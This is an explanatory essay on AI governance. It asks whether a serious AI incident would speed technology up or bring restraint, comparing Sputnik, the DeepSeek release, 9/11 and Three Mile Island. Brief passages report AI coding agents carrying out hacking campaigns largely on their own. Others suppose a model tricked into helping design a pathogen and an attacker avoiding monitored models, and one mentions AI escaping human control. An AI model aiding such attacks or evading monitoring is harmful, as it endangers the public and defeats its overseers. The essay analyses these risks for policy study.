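# Crises that accelerated technology: Sputnik, 9/11 and Operation Warp Speed as analogies for AI

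## The prediction that an AI incident would speed technology up

In AI governance, a warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but not so severe that it is too late to respond. Examples might include a cyberattack in which AI agents cut off a region's electricity, or an outbreak of a disease that a terrorist designed with an AI model's help. Some writers expect governments to respond to a warning shot with restraint, meaning any measure that slows, limits or halts the development or release of a technology, from a licensing rule to an outright ban. Others expect a crash program, a government effort to get a technology quickly, marked by new money, a new or newly empowered organization, shortened procedures and a deadline.

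Some people predict that an AI incident would lead to a crash program that speeds up defensive AI, instead of slowing AI down. Defensive AI is AI that people build or use to protect against attacks, accidents or misuse, including those that involve AI. The prediction has some historical support. The United States built technology faster after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2020, when Operation Warp Speed hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. In 2025 and 2026 commentators compared each of these episodes with a recent event in AI, and the prediction underlies their comparisons.

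### Two meanings of acceleration

After a shock, a government can speed up the technology that caused the alarm or a countermeasure that protects against the hazard. With a virus the two are clearly different, since a government can spend heavily on vaccines while it shuts down the laboratories that make viruses more dangerous.

The difference is much less clear with AI, which is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both attack and defense. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both engineers who want to repair them and criminals who want to exploit them. So a government that pays for better cyber defense after an attack may in practice be paying for more capable frontier models (the most capable models existing at a given time). It could instead pay engineers to repair old software with existing models, or arrange managed access, in which a company gives a powerful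 model to selected users such as cyber defenders before, or instead of, a public release. Against an engineered disease, it could buy masks and air filters. Governments could therefore speed up defensive AI while limiting frontier models quite strictly, so anyone who predicts a speedup should specify which of the two they mean.

Which of these a government chooses depends partly on which proposals are already prepared. A policy window is a short period after a shock when measures that had been politically impossible can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon described such windows as opening when a problem that nobody can deny any longer coincides with a workable proposal and a political mood that favors action. The shock supplies the problem and perhaps the mood, but not the proposal, which somebody has to push through before attention fades. After scientists found a hole in the ozone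 layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments took only two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible. They could act this quickly partly because the UN's environment program had already built the framework for a treaty and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell.

Kingdon's account favors neither speed nor restraint. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, applies similar reasoning to AI. It treats the arrival of Anthropic's model Mythos as a warning shot and urges the Trump administration to hire technical staff and standardize its testing of models before the next such jump in capability. Otherwise, it argues, officials may then have only one option left, either a crackdown or accepting the new model's place in society. Acceptance is neither restraint nor a crash program, so it should be included as a separate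 possible outcome.

### Why alarm may not turn into restraint

In 2026, advocates of a halt to frontier AI development set out eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet before it led to effective limits on AI:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
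- Sudden: it happens over a short period, so that people share a moment of alarm and do not get used to the harm bit by bit.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what the audience had thought plausible. People do not revise their beliefs over something they saw coming.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it. Whether AI really did matters less.
- Producing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, where another event might make them enthusiastic.
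- Response available: a well-formed policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

Most of these conditions concern whether people notice the incident. An incident can alarm the whole world and still not meet the condition on backlash, which is the one advocates of a halt expect to be the problem.

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure easily meets the first condition. Even without AI agents, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and a ransom attack in 2021 led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop fuel deliveries to the southeastern United States. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its coding agent, Claude Code, had done most of the work on its own, and in 2025 and 2026 intruders used such agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. An attack can also be visceral if it disrupts daily life. The pipeline attack caused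 no physical damage and never reached the control systems, but drivers queued for gasoline and the White House intervened. The attacks in Ukraine were more sophisticated, but few people outside the security field remember them. A cyberattack is less likely to be surprising, because experts have warned of such attacks for years and each one makes the next seem more ordinary.

Attribution may be fairly easy too. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the intruders wrote code revealed that they were using AI, and in the 2025 campaign Anthropic reported what its own model had done. Even so, the most likely result is a demand for more AI. Anthropic justified continuing to develop such models by saying that the abilities that make them useful to attackers also make them crucial to defenders. If the attacker is a hostile state, people will probably direct their anger at that state, and the larger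 crisis will leave them little energy for thinking about AI policy. Proponents of the argument concede that if the attacks went on and AI-assisted defense visibly failed to stop them, people might stop believing that more AI is the remedy.

A pandemic would be a greater shock, but it would be harder to blame on AI. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or even the 1918 influenza came from, and it would be harder still to establish that AI had helped someone design a pathogen. The company that ran the model might find the conversations in its records, but it might also have deleted them or choose not to disclose them. A careful attacker would have spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoided monitored models altogether. Meanwhile, researchers would be using AI to fight the disease and to screen orders for synthetic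 DNA, so governments would have good reason to want more AI and little time to regulate the companies that make it.

The two examples suggest that knowing AI caused an incident is not enough to make it a useful warning. In the cyberattack example, everyone may know that AI was responsible, and demand for defensive AI still rises. This reasoning is about events that have not happened on that scale. The people making the argument also want governments to act now, and the claim that no useful warning will come supports their case, though that doesn't make them wrong.

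Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also want a halt, reach much the same view in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt and fail. Any disaster that leaves time to respond must therefore come from a much weaker system, and people can always draw the wrong lesson from that. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the companies might plead to be allowed to "rush ahead to build a better pandemic-defense AI". If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

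Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical, but they cite COVID-19 as evidence that it isn't. They argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory leak should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more lethal or contagious. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the US government was inclined to stop funding it. They also take an odd encouragement from September 11. Some officials had wanted to topple Iraq's government before the attacks, and they used the attacks to pursue that goal even though Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. This is another policy window, and September 11 can therefore support both the prediction that an AI incident would speed the technology up and the hope that one would lead to restraint.

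Other advocates of restraint reject all these comparisons. After most disasters, they argue, politicians could wait to act because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everybody, including politicians, and there is no guarantee that a smaller one would come first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power, and might act before any incident occurred. On this view, the best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but failed to agree on the details.

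The point about personal stakes has some merit, but it depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger, which is a big assumption. The nuclear comparison also seems to cover only half the history. The governments that first grasped what an atomic bomb could do responded with a crash program to build one, and the disarmament they said they wanted did not follow. Leaders who fear for their own lives have a reason to stop a dangerous technology if they believe rivals will stop too, but otherwise they have a reason to develop it first.

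### The selection problem and Three Mile Island

Writers chose Sputnik, September 11 and Warp Speed because technology sped up afterwards, so the three cases can't show how often shocks have that effect. Estimating that would require collecting shocks without regard to what followed, then counting how many led to crash programs, how many to restraint and how many to little change. Someone searching history for crash programs could find three whether nine in ten shocks speed technology up or only one in ten. The cases can still help explain how acceleration happens and what it requires.

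The most commonly cited counterexample is nuclear power in the United States. On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure, made worse by mechanical faults and operator errors, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Nobody launched a crash program to build reactors, and the usual account is that the accident destroyed the industry.

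The simple version of that story is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures in the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | New reactor orders | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
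| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |

Reactor orders collapsed between 1973 and 1975, four years before the accident. An official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed this to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. In the second half of 1974 alone, utilities announced that they would defer about half of all nuclear projects. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, give more detail on the causes. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut growth in electricity use from about 7% a year to around 3%. Utilities like to keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, which is ruinous for anyone borrowing to build a plant over many years. Utilities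 eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, and Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, give the same share for cancellations from 1960 to 2010.

The accident did matter. Regulators kept issuing construction permits, which lag behind orders, until 1978 and then stopped. They issued no full-power operating licenses in 1979, after issuing four the year before. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants then under construction, and that the accident damaged public trust. At Forked River in New Jersey, the accident was one of several causes of the project's failure. According to Power Magazine, the owner halted construction in 1974 because of financial cutbacks and protests, later resumed it, and gave up in 1980, citing money troubles that stemmed from Three Mile Island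 and doubt about getting a license.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go further and conclude that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. Taken literally, the claim about the fleet doesn't fit the figures. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* counts 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 at the end of 1990, because utilities kept finishing plants they had already begun. The claim is more plausible for new orders. No one can know whether orders would have recovered in the 1980s without the accident, but it seems doubtful given so much spare capacity and such high interest rates.

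Three Mile Island is a counterexample to the idea that shocks always speed technology up, but a weaker one than its reputation suggests, because the nuclear industry had lost most of its new customers before the accident. If weak demand explains much of the restraint that followed, an accident in an industry with eager buyers and government backing might lead to much less restraint.

### Four questions for each precedent

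The same four questions apply to Sputnik, September 11, Operation Warp Speed and the AI episodes that writers have compared with them.

1. Was it a crash program by the definition? Bigger budgets alone do not make one. There should also be a new or newly empowered organization, shortened procedures and a deadline.
2. Who was blamed? Anger at a foreign government or a terrorist group may leave a technology untouched, or make people want more of it.
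3. What was accelerated, the hazard or a countermeasure? For a dual-use technology the answer may be both.
4. What restraint came with it? A government in a hurry can still impose limits, and a search for acceleration alone will miss them.

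## Sputnik, 1957, and the DeepSeek comparison

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik 1 was a 183-pound aluminum sphere that did little besides transmit a radio signal, and it fell out of orbit three months later. Sputnik 2 followed on November 3, weighing 1,120 pounds and carrying a dog named Laika. Within a year the United States had launched satellites of its own, opened a civilian space agency and a new military research agency, and passed a law that put federal money into education. When writers on AI call something a "Sputnik moment", they usually have this response in mind.

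### What Sputnik caused and what it sped up

The American response to Sputnik built almost entirely on earlier work. The United States had announced a satellite program in July 1955 as part of the International Geophysical Year. The government chose the Vanguard project over a competing Army plan. Work on Vanguard began that September, according to NASA's chronology of the period.

| US measure | Date | What existed before Sputnik |
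|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1, the first US satellite | January 31, 1958 | An Army rocket and an unapproved satellite plan |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) | February 7, 1958 | Separate research programs in the armed services |
| Vanguard 1 | March 17, 1958 | A satellite project begun in 1955 |
| National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA | July 29, 1958 | An aviation research agency with about 8,000 staff |
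| National Defense Education Act | September 2, 1958 | Education bills that had stalled in Congress |

Without Sputnik, Vanguard 1 would probably still have flown, perhaps a little later, but Explorer 1 probably would not have, because the Army had no permission to launch it.

The education law is the clearest example of a crisis helping an old proposal pass. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama had introduced education bills for years. WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* reports that some lawmakers feared federal interference in religious matters, and Southerners feared that federal money would force their schools to integrate. After Sputnik, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested promoting an education bill as a defense measure. Elliott and Senator Lister Hill then renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S.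 Capitol Visitor Center. It became law on September 2, 1958, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's policy window, because the proposal existed before the problem it was supposed to solve.

### How a satellite became a missile threat

President Eisenhower did not want a race. On October 9 he told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it added no threat to the United States. According to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of the agency's history of the period, his administration saw an advantage in the launch because Sputnik had crossed many borders without any government protesting, which set a precedent for the spy satellites the United States wanted to fly.

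Much of the public concluded that the Soviets had pulled ahead. They had launched Sputnik on a modified R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) first flown successfully that August. A rocket that can lift a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". The contrast with Vanguard's first satellite, which was going to weigh only about three and a half pounds, added to the alarm. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, the historian Roger Launius compares the effect on American opinion to that of Pearl Harbor and calls the technological gap an illusion.

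"Illusion" may be slightly too strong. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department conceded to senators that the Soviets had a more powerful rocket engine, though he thought the US missile program was ahead overall. He also said nobody had sped up US rocket programs since Sputnik, because there was no need to. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, took this for complacency. His hearings opened on November 25, 1957, and 73 witnesses testified, including the head of Vanguard, who said he could have beaten Sputnik if anyone had answered his 1955 request for higher priority. Johnson was a Democrat investigating a Republican administration, and Launius thinks he was sincerely worried and well aware of the political opportunity.

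On December 6, with reporters watching, a Vanguard rocket rose about a yard above its launch pad, fell back and exploded. By then Eisenhower had begun to make concessions. He had asked for an Army rocket on October 8, but the order took a month to reach the Army's rocket team, who then needed only 12 weeks to put Explorer 1 into orbit. In February 1958 he still resisted a crash effort to reach the moon, saying "we didn't have any enemies on the moon", but he agreed that work could go ahead if it could use an existing rocket.

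According to NASA's account of its founding, Eisenhower proposed the agency on April 2, and both chambers of Congress passed bills by mid-June. Senators pushed for a powerful policy board above the agency, but Eisenhower thought the board would usurp his authority. Johnson ended the dispute by suggesting that the president chair it.

### What happened to the budgets

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the research at US universities. In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok repeats the common claim that its funding tripled in a year and grew more than tenfold by the end of the decade. The official figures show slightly less growth. The NSF figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation*, and the NASA figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. All are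 in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NSF appropriation | NASA budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40 | none |
| 1958 | 52 | none |
| 1959 | 138 | 331 |
| 1960 | 153 | 524 |
| 1961 | 176 | 964 |
| 1965 | 420 | 5,250 |
| 1968 | 495 | 4,587 |

Fiscal year 1958 began in July 1957, so fiscal year 1959 was the first full budget year after Sputnik. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) appropriation for 1959 was about 2.7 times that of 1958 and more than three times that of 1957. In a separate series from the NSF, its education spending rose from $19 million to $61 million in that one year, while research spending rose less steeply. Total spending in that series had already more than doubled between 1956 and 1957, before Sputnik's launch. The tenfold increase did not come until 1965.

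NASA's first budget also included existing money. Eisenhower transferred projects and funds to the agency from other programs, and about 8,000 of its 8,240 staff came from its predecessor. Its budget then nearly tripled in two years. The enormous rise after 1961 followed Yuri Gagarin's flight into orbit that April and the decision by Eisenhower's successor, President Kennedy, to land people on the moon before the decade was out. Sputnik alone therefore doesn't explain the Apollo budget.

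The response of 1957 and 1958 therefore only partly fits the definition of a crash program. The government provided new money and created new organizations, and the Army rushed to launch a satellite. But the space program as a whole had no deadline until Kennedy set one.

### The missile gap and imagined races

The fear of Soviet missiles outlasted both Sputnik satellites. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret review that Eisenhower had commissioned, warned of a coming "missile gap". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA then projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

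Part of the mistake was comparing the number of missiles analysts estimated the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". High estimates also suited the Air Force, which wanted missiles, and Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the familiar story that officials had kept Kennedy uninformed. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the estimates as reasonable but wrong, and its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft internal paper, says they contributed to the crisis without causing it. The agency was hardly a neutral judge, though its own projections had been falling since 1957 while the public alarm continued.

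Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses the episode to warn people who work on AI. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, were clever and well-meaning. They believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian power, so they argued for a sprint to build missiles. But the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large build-up, and in Belfield's view the main effect was to bring forward a dangerous American build-up by perhaps five years. He tells a similar story about the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared a German atomic bomb, though Germany had decided in 1942 not to pursue one.

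Belfield worries that AI researchers will one day believe that a rival, most likely China, is about to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They might then back a national sprint costing 0.4% of GDP a year, or about $84 billion, the same share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks. He advises checking that the rival really is racing. Governments could track computing power, spending and whether leading researchers stop publishing. He also warns about secrecy, because the 1961 estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret, so the myth persisted in public for months. He reminds scientists that a sprint needs their help and that they can refuse.

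Two commenters raised good objections. One suspected hindsight, since the Soviets did seem poised to dominate rocketry in 1957, and doing nothing might have been disastrous if the fears had been correct. The other pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited him and passed quickly over mistakes in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield largely agreed. He considers the decisions of 1957 to 1959 defensible given what people knew, and he offers the missile gap as a cautionary tale without claiming to show how common such mistakes are.

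His figure of five years is hard to check. By his own timeline, the United States was already testing an ICBM in June 1957, so it would have had some missiles fairly soon anyway. His observation that the build-up continued after 1961, when the government knew there was no missile gap, is better supported. If faulty intelligence started an AI race, correcting it might not be enough to stop the race.

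### Restraint after Sputnik

Some restraint did follow. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the moratorium held until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit and the moon, and barred countries from claiming territory there.

Sputnik contributed only a little to the moratorium. Most of the public pressure came from fear of radioactive fallout, which had been a worldwide issue since an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But Sputnik changed who advised the president. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and moved a committee of scientists into the White House. These advisers were more optimistic than the Pentagon that the United States could detect cheating on a test ban, which made a moratorium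 easier to accept.

The treaty has a more obvious connection to Sputnik, since rules for orbit weren't needed until a country could reach it. Still, it took almost ten years, and in the meantime the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments into a partial test ban. Belfield notes that these years also produced the founding books of arms control, and that people from the same circle later contributed to the first US-Soviet nuclear arms agreement in 1972. None of these measures slowed the development of rockets. Missiles could still pass through space, and so could spy satellites, as Eisenhower had hoped.

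### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best reasoning model OpenAI then had on the market and that anyone could download. According to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, training DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had cost only $5.6 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The full cost, with hardware, staff and experiments, was much higher. On January 27, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. That day, Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the venture capitalist's comparison, which caught on. Soon afterward, his colleague Alex Rampell (2025) wrote in The Free Press's version of *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that the analogy "probably understates" the event, because people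 can copy software instantly, unlike rockets.

Like Sputnik, R1 was a rival's success. It hurt nobody, and no system failed. People who see a rival succeed with a technology tend to want more of it themselves, while an accident gives them a reason to doubt it. So the two episodes may be a fair guide to how the United States would react if China unveiled a far stronger model or used one in an attack, but they are a much weaker guide to how it would react if an American company lost control of its own system.

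Several analysts thought the label was wrong even for R1. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organization, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that it was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He judged DeepSeek's best work to be about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia's chips and American research, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik with their own technology and kept it secret. Huw Roberts, who wrote the RUSI analysis, added that DeepSeek had obtained its chips before US export controls covered them, and that Western companies already knew many of its techniques. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan argued that AI competition is a long series of steps in which each country builds on the other's work, so no single launch can settle it, though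 he allowed that the next Chinese breakthrough might earn the name. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

These criticisms of the label are mostly right about the technology, but they might also apply to Sputnik. The Soviets led in heavy rockets but little else, and Congress acted because it believed the gap was wider. A government can therefore launch a crash program even when its rival's lead is exaggerated or nonexistent.

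The critics weren't asking the United States to slow down, either. Atalan wanted more investment in AI infrastructure. Fist wanted a team of technical experts inside government who could assess foreign models before they made headlines, and a research effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to understand how AI models work internally. He also proposed "pre-deployment hardening", in which a company that discovered new hacking abilities in an unreleased model would warn the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, then use the model to find and repair flaws before other people had the same abilities. Fist preferred this defensive use of AI to relying on safety tests before release, since developers elsewhere would soon publish similar models anyway. He did support restraining China through continued export controls on chips.

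### What the US government did after DeepSeek

Tabarrok thinks the United States answered Sputnik with ambition and DeepSeek with "anxiety and retreat". He points to tariffs, attacks on universities and proposed cuts of nearly 40% to the National Institutes of Health and 56% to the National Science Foundation. He asks his readers why the two responses differed and doesn't fully answer, but he notes that the big technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government does. That spending probably explains much of the difference. In 1957 only a government could pay for a space program, but in the month DeepSeek released R1, private investors announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI. The politics also differed, because Eisenhower faced a Congress run by the opposition, which stood to gain from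 public alarm, while in 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers.

The cuts were also only proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2026, a cut of 56.9%, but proposed raising AI funding 3.1% above its 2024 level, to $655 million. The Senate appropriations committee backed $9.0 billion for the whole agency and the House committee $7.0 billion. In early January 2026, the NSF was still running on a temporary extension of its 2025 funding. The administration was protecting AI research while trying to shrink most other research, nearly the opposite of the broad expansion after Sputnik.

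The government's AI policy is difficult to trace back to R1. President Trump had ordered an AI action plan on January 23, 2025, four days before Nvidia's shares fell. A year after R1's release, Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that the "Sputnik Moment" had sputtered, though he granted that it had been something of a wake-up call.

The nearest thing to a crash program came on November 24, 2025, when Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House (2025) said the challenge required an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also invoked Apollo. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*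 (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. The mission is mainly about using AI for science, with defense against AI a lesser concern at most. It belongs to an existing department, and an executive order cannot appropriate money. Trump signed the order ten months after R1 appeared, whereas Congress passed the law creating NASA within ten months of Sputnik.

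## September 11, 2001, and the comparison with rogue AI agents

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The United States responded faster and much more broadly than it had to Sputnik. Within days, Congress authorized military force and approved $40 billion in emergency spending, and in 2002 it merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The US intelligence budget grew from $26.7 billion in 1998 to $80.1 billion in 2010, partly because of inflation and two wars.

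The hijackers used knives and ordinary passenger jets, so nobody had a new technology to blame. Americans blamed a foreign enemy, and their government hurried to build countermeasures.

### Surveillance

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The act included several powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Section 215 let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Also that October, under a secret presidential order, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In 2006 a secret court accepted Section 215 as the legal basis for this collection.

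The public learned of the program in June 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, reported on it in January 2014. According to the law firm Hunton, the board concluded that the program went beyond what the statute allowed. An excerpt published by Free Government Information shows that the board also found no case in which the program had directly helped uncover an unknown terrorist plot. Two of the board's five members dissented.

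A year later, Common Dreams (2015) noted that the government still had not followed the board's first recommendation, to end the program. Congress ended bulk collection that June with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required court approval for narrower searches. The NSA abandoned the narrower program in 2019. By the board's count, that program had cost about $100 million and produced one significant investigation. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

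### Airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) fits the definition of a crash program better than anything the government did after Sputnik. Congress created it in November 2001 with new money and hiring powers, and gave it one year to replace private airport screeners with federal employees. The agency met the deadline, hiring more than 40,000 screeners. It now costs more than $10 billion a year.

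The checkpoints' results are harder to defend. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover DHS testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners reportedly failed most such tests in 2017 too. The testers knew the system's weaknesses, and the tests can't measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter. But nobody can credit the checkpoints alone for the absence of another attack like September 11, because airlines also reinforced cockpit doors and passengers learned to fight back.

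### The anthrax letters and biodefense

A week after the attacks, somebody began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The National Institutes of Health increased its spending on biodefense research from well under $100 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. In 2004 Project BioShield set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had almost no commercial market. Its first big contract was $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, but the government cancelled it in 2006 after the small company VaxGen missed its deadlines. The Project BioShield Act also let regulators authorize unapproved products in an emergency, which they did for the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

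The money also paid for high-containment laboratories, where researchers handle pathogens that can spread through the air and kill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 415 registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. It found that no agency was responsible for tracking the total and warned that more laboratories meant more risk overall. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for years to other laboratories, whose staff believed the spores were dead.

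Meanwhile the FBI had traced the letters to the biodefense program itself. In 2008 it was preparing a case against Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick in Maryland, when he killed himself. The Justice Department suggested that he had feared for the future of his vaccine work, which the attacks then rescued. In 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. It found them consistent with those in a flask Ivins kept, but thought the FBI had overstated the link.

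Even if the FBI was wrong to accuse Ivins, a defensive program may well have supplied the weapon, because the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories had shared for research. The government responded by giving more people access to such material. It also added some restrictions. A 2002 law required laboratories to register their most dangerous pathogens, and in 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, then lifted the pause three years later.

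### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the military research agency founded after Sputnik, opened an office to develop Total Information Awareness. The program aimed to detect terrorist plots by searching for patterns in travel, financial, medical and other records. John Poindexter, President Reagan's former national security adviser, ran it. Courts had overturned his convictions in the Iran-Contra scandal.

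Newspaper columnists and civil liberties groups attacked the program late in 2002. Early in 2003 Congress barred its use on Americans without specific approval. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but few critics were satisfied. That summer Poindexter's office proposed a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned in August. In September Congress cut off funding and closed the office.

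This happened only two years after the attacks, while fear of terrorism was still high, and it shows that Congress can stop a technology during a build-up. But the law still allowed some of the tools in foreign intelligence work. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that several projects had moved under new names to a research group at the NSA, while research on protecting privacy had ended. That research was the part of the program most likely to limit abuse.

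### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known version of the ratchet argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which holds that government grows during a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back.

Higgs's argument holds up fairly well for the organizations and buildings created after 2001. DHS and the TSA are permanent, and so are most of the laboratories. Screeners began asking all passengers to remove their shoes in 2006, in response to a failed bombing in 2001, and stopped only in 2025. Legal powers were less durable. Bulk collection of phone records ended after about 14 years. Congress had given Section 215 an expiry date, which forced repeated votes, and legislators and voters learned from Snowden's leak that the section was being used for bulk collection. The expiry date might have achieved little without the leak,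 since Congress had already renewed the section several times.

One weakness of this argument is that nobody can say when the emergency ended, so some of these measures may have lasted because terrorism remained a danger. The ratchet can also keep restrictions in place, as it did with the registration of pathogens. If Congress passed a strict AI licensing law after an incident, the law might be as hard to repeal as a crash program would be to end.

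### Too little imagination and too much

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers how the attacks affected the balance of power inside the Bush administration. The administration had several factions on foreign policy. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" approach. Colin Powell's State Department was cautious, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, cared mostly about Russia and China. Another group, including Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld, wanted to use American power against hostile regimes such as Iraq's.

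Shlegeris thinks an invasion of Iraq would have been out of the question before September 11. The attacks had no connection to Iraq, but they seemed to confirm that group's view of the world, and it came to dominate. Cheney was also thinking about far worse attacks, such as the release of smallpox in a city. Voters did not demand a war with Iraq until the administration began to argue for one. Shlegeris infers that an AI disaster might likewise lead to drastic measures with little direct connection to what went wrong. A serious case of misuse, for example, might empower officials who mostly fear that AI will escape human control. He adds that they might make bad policy or carry it out terribly.

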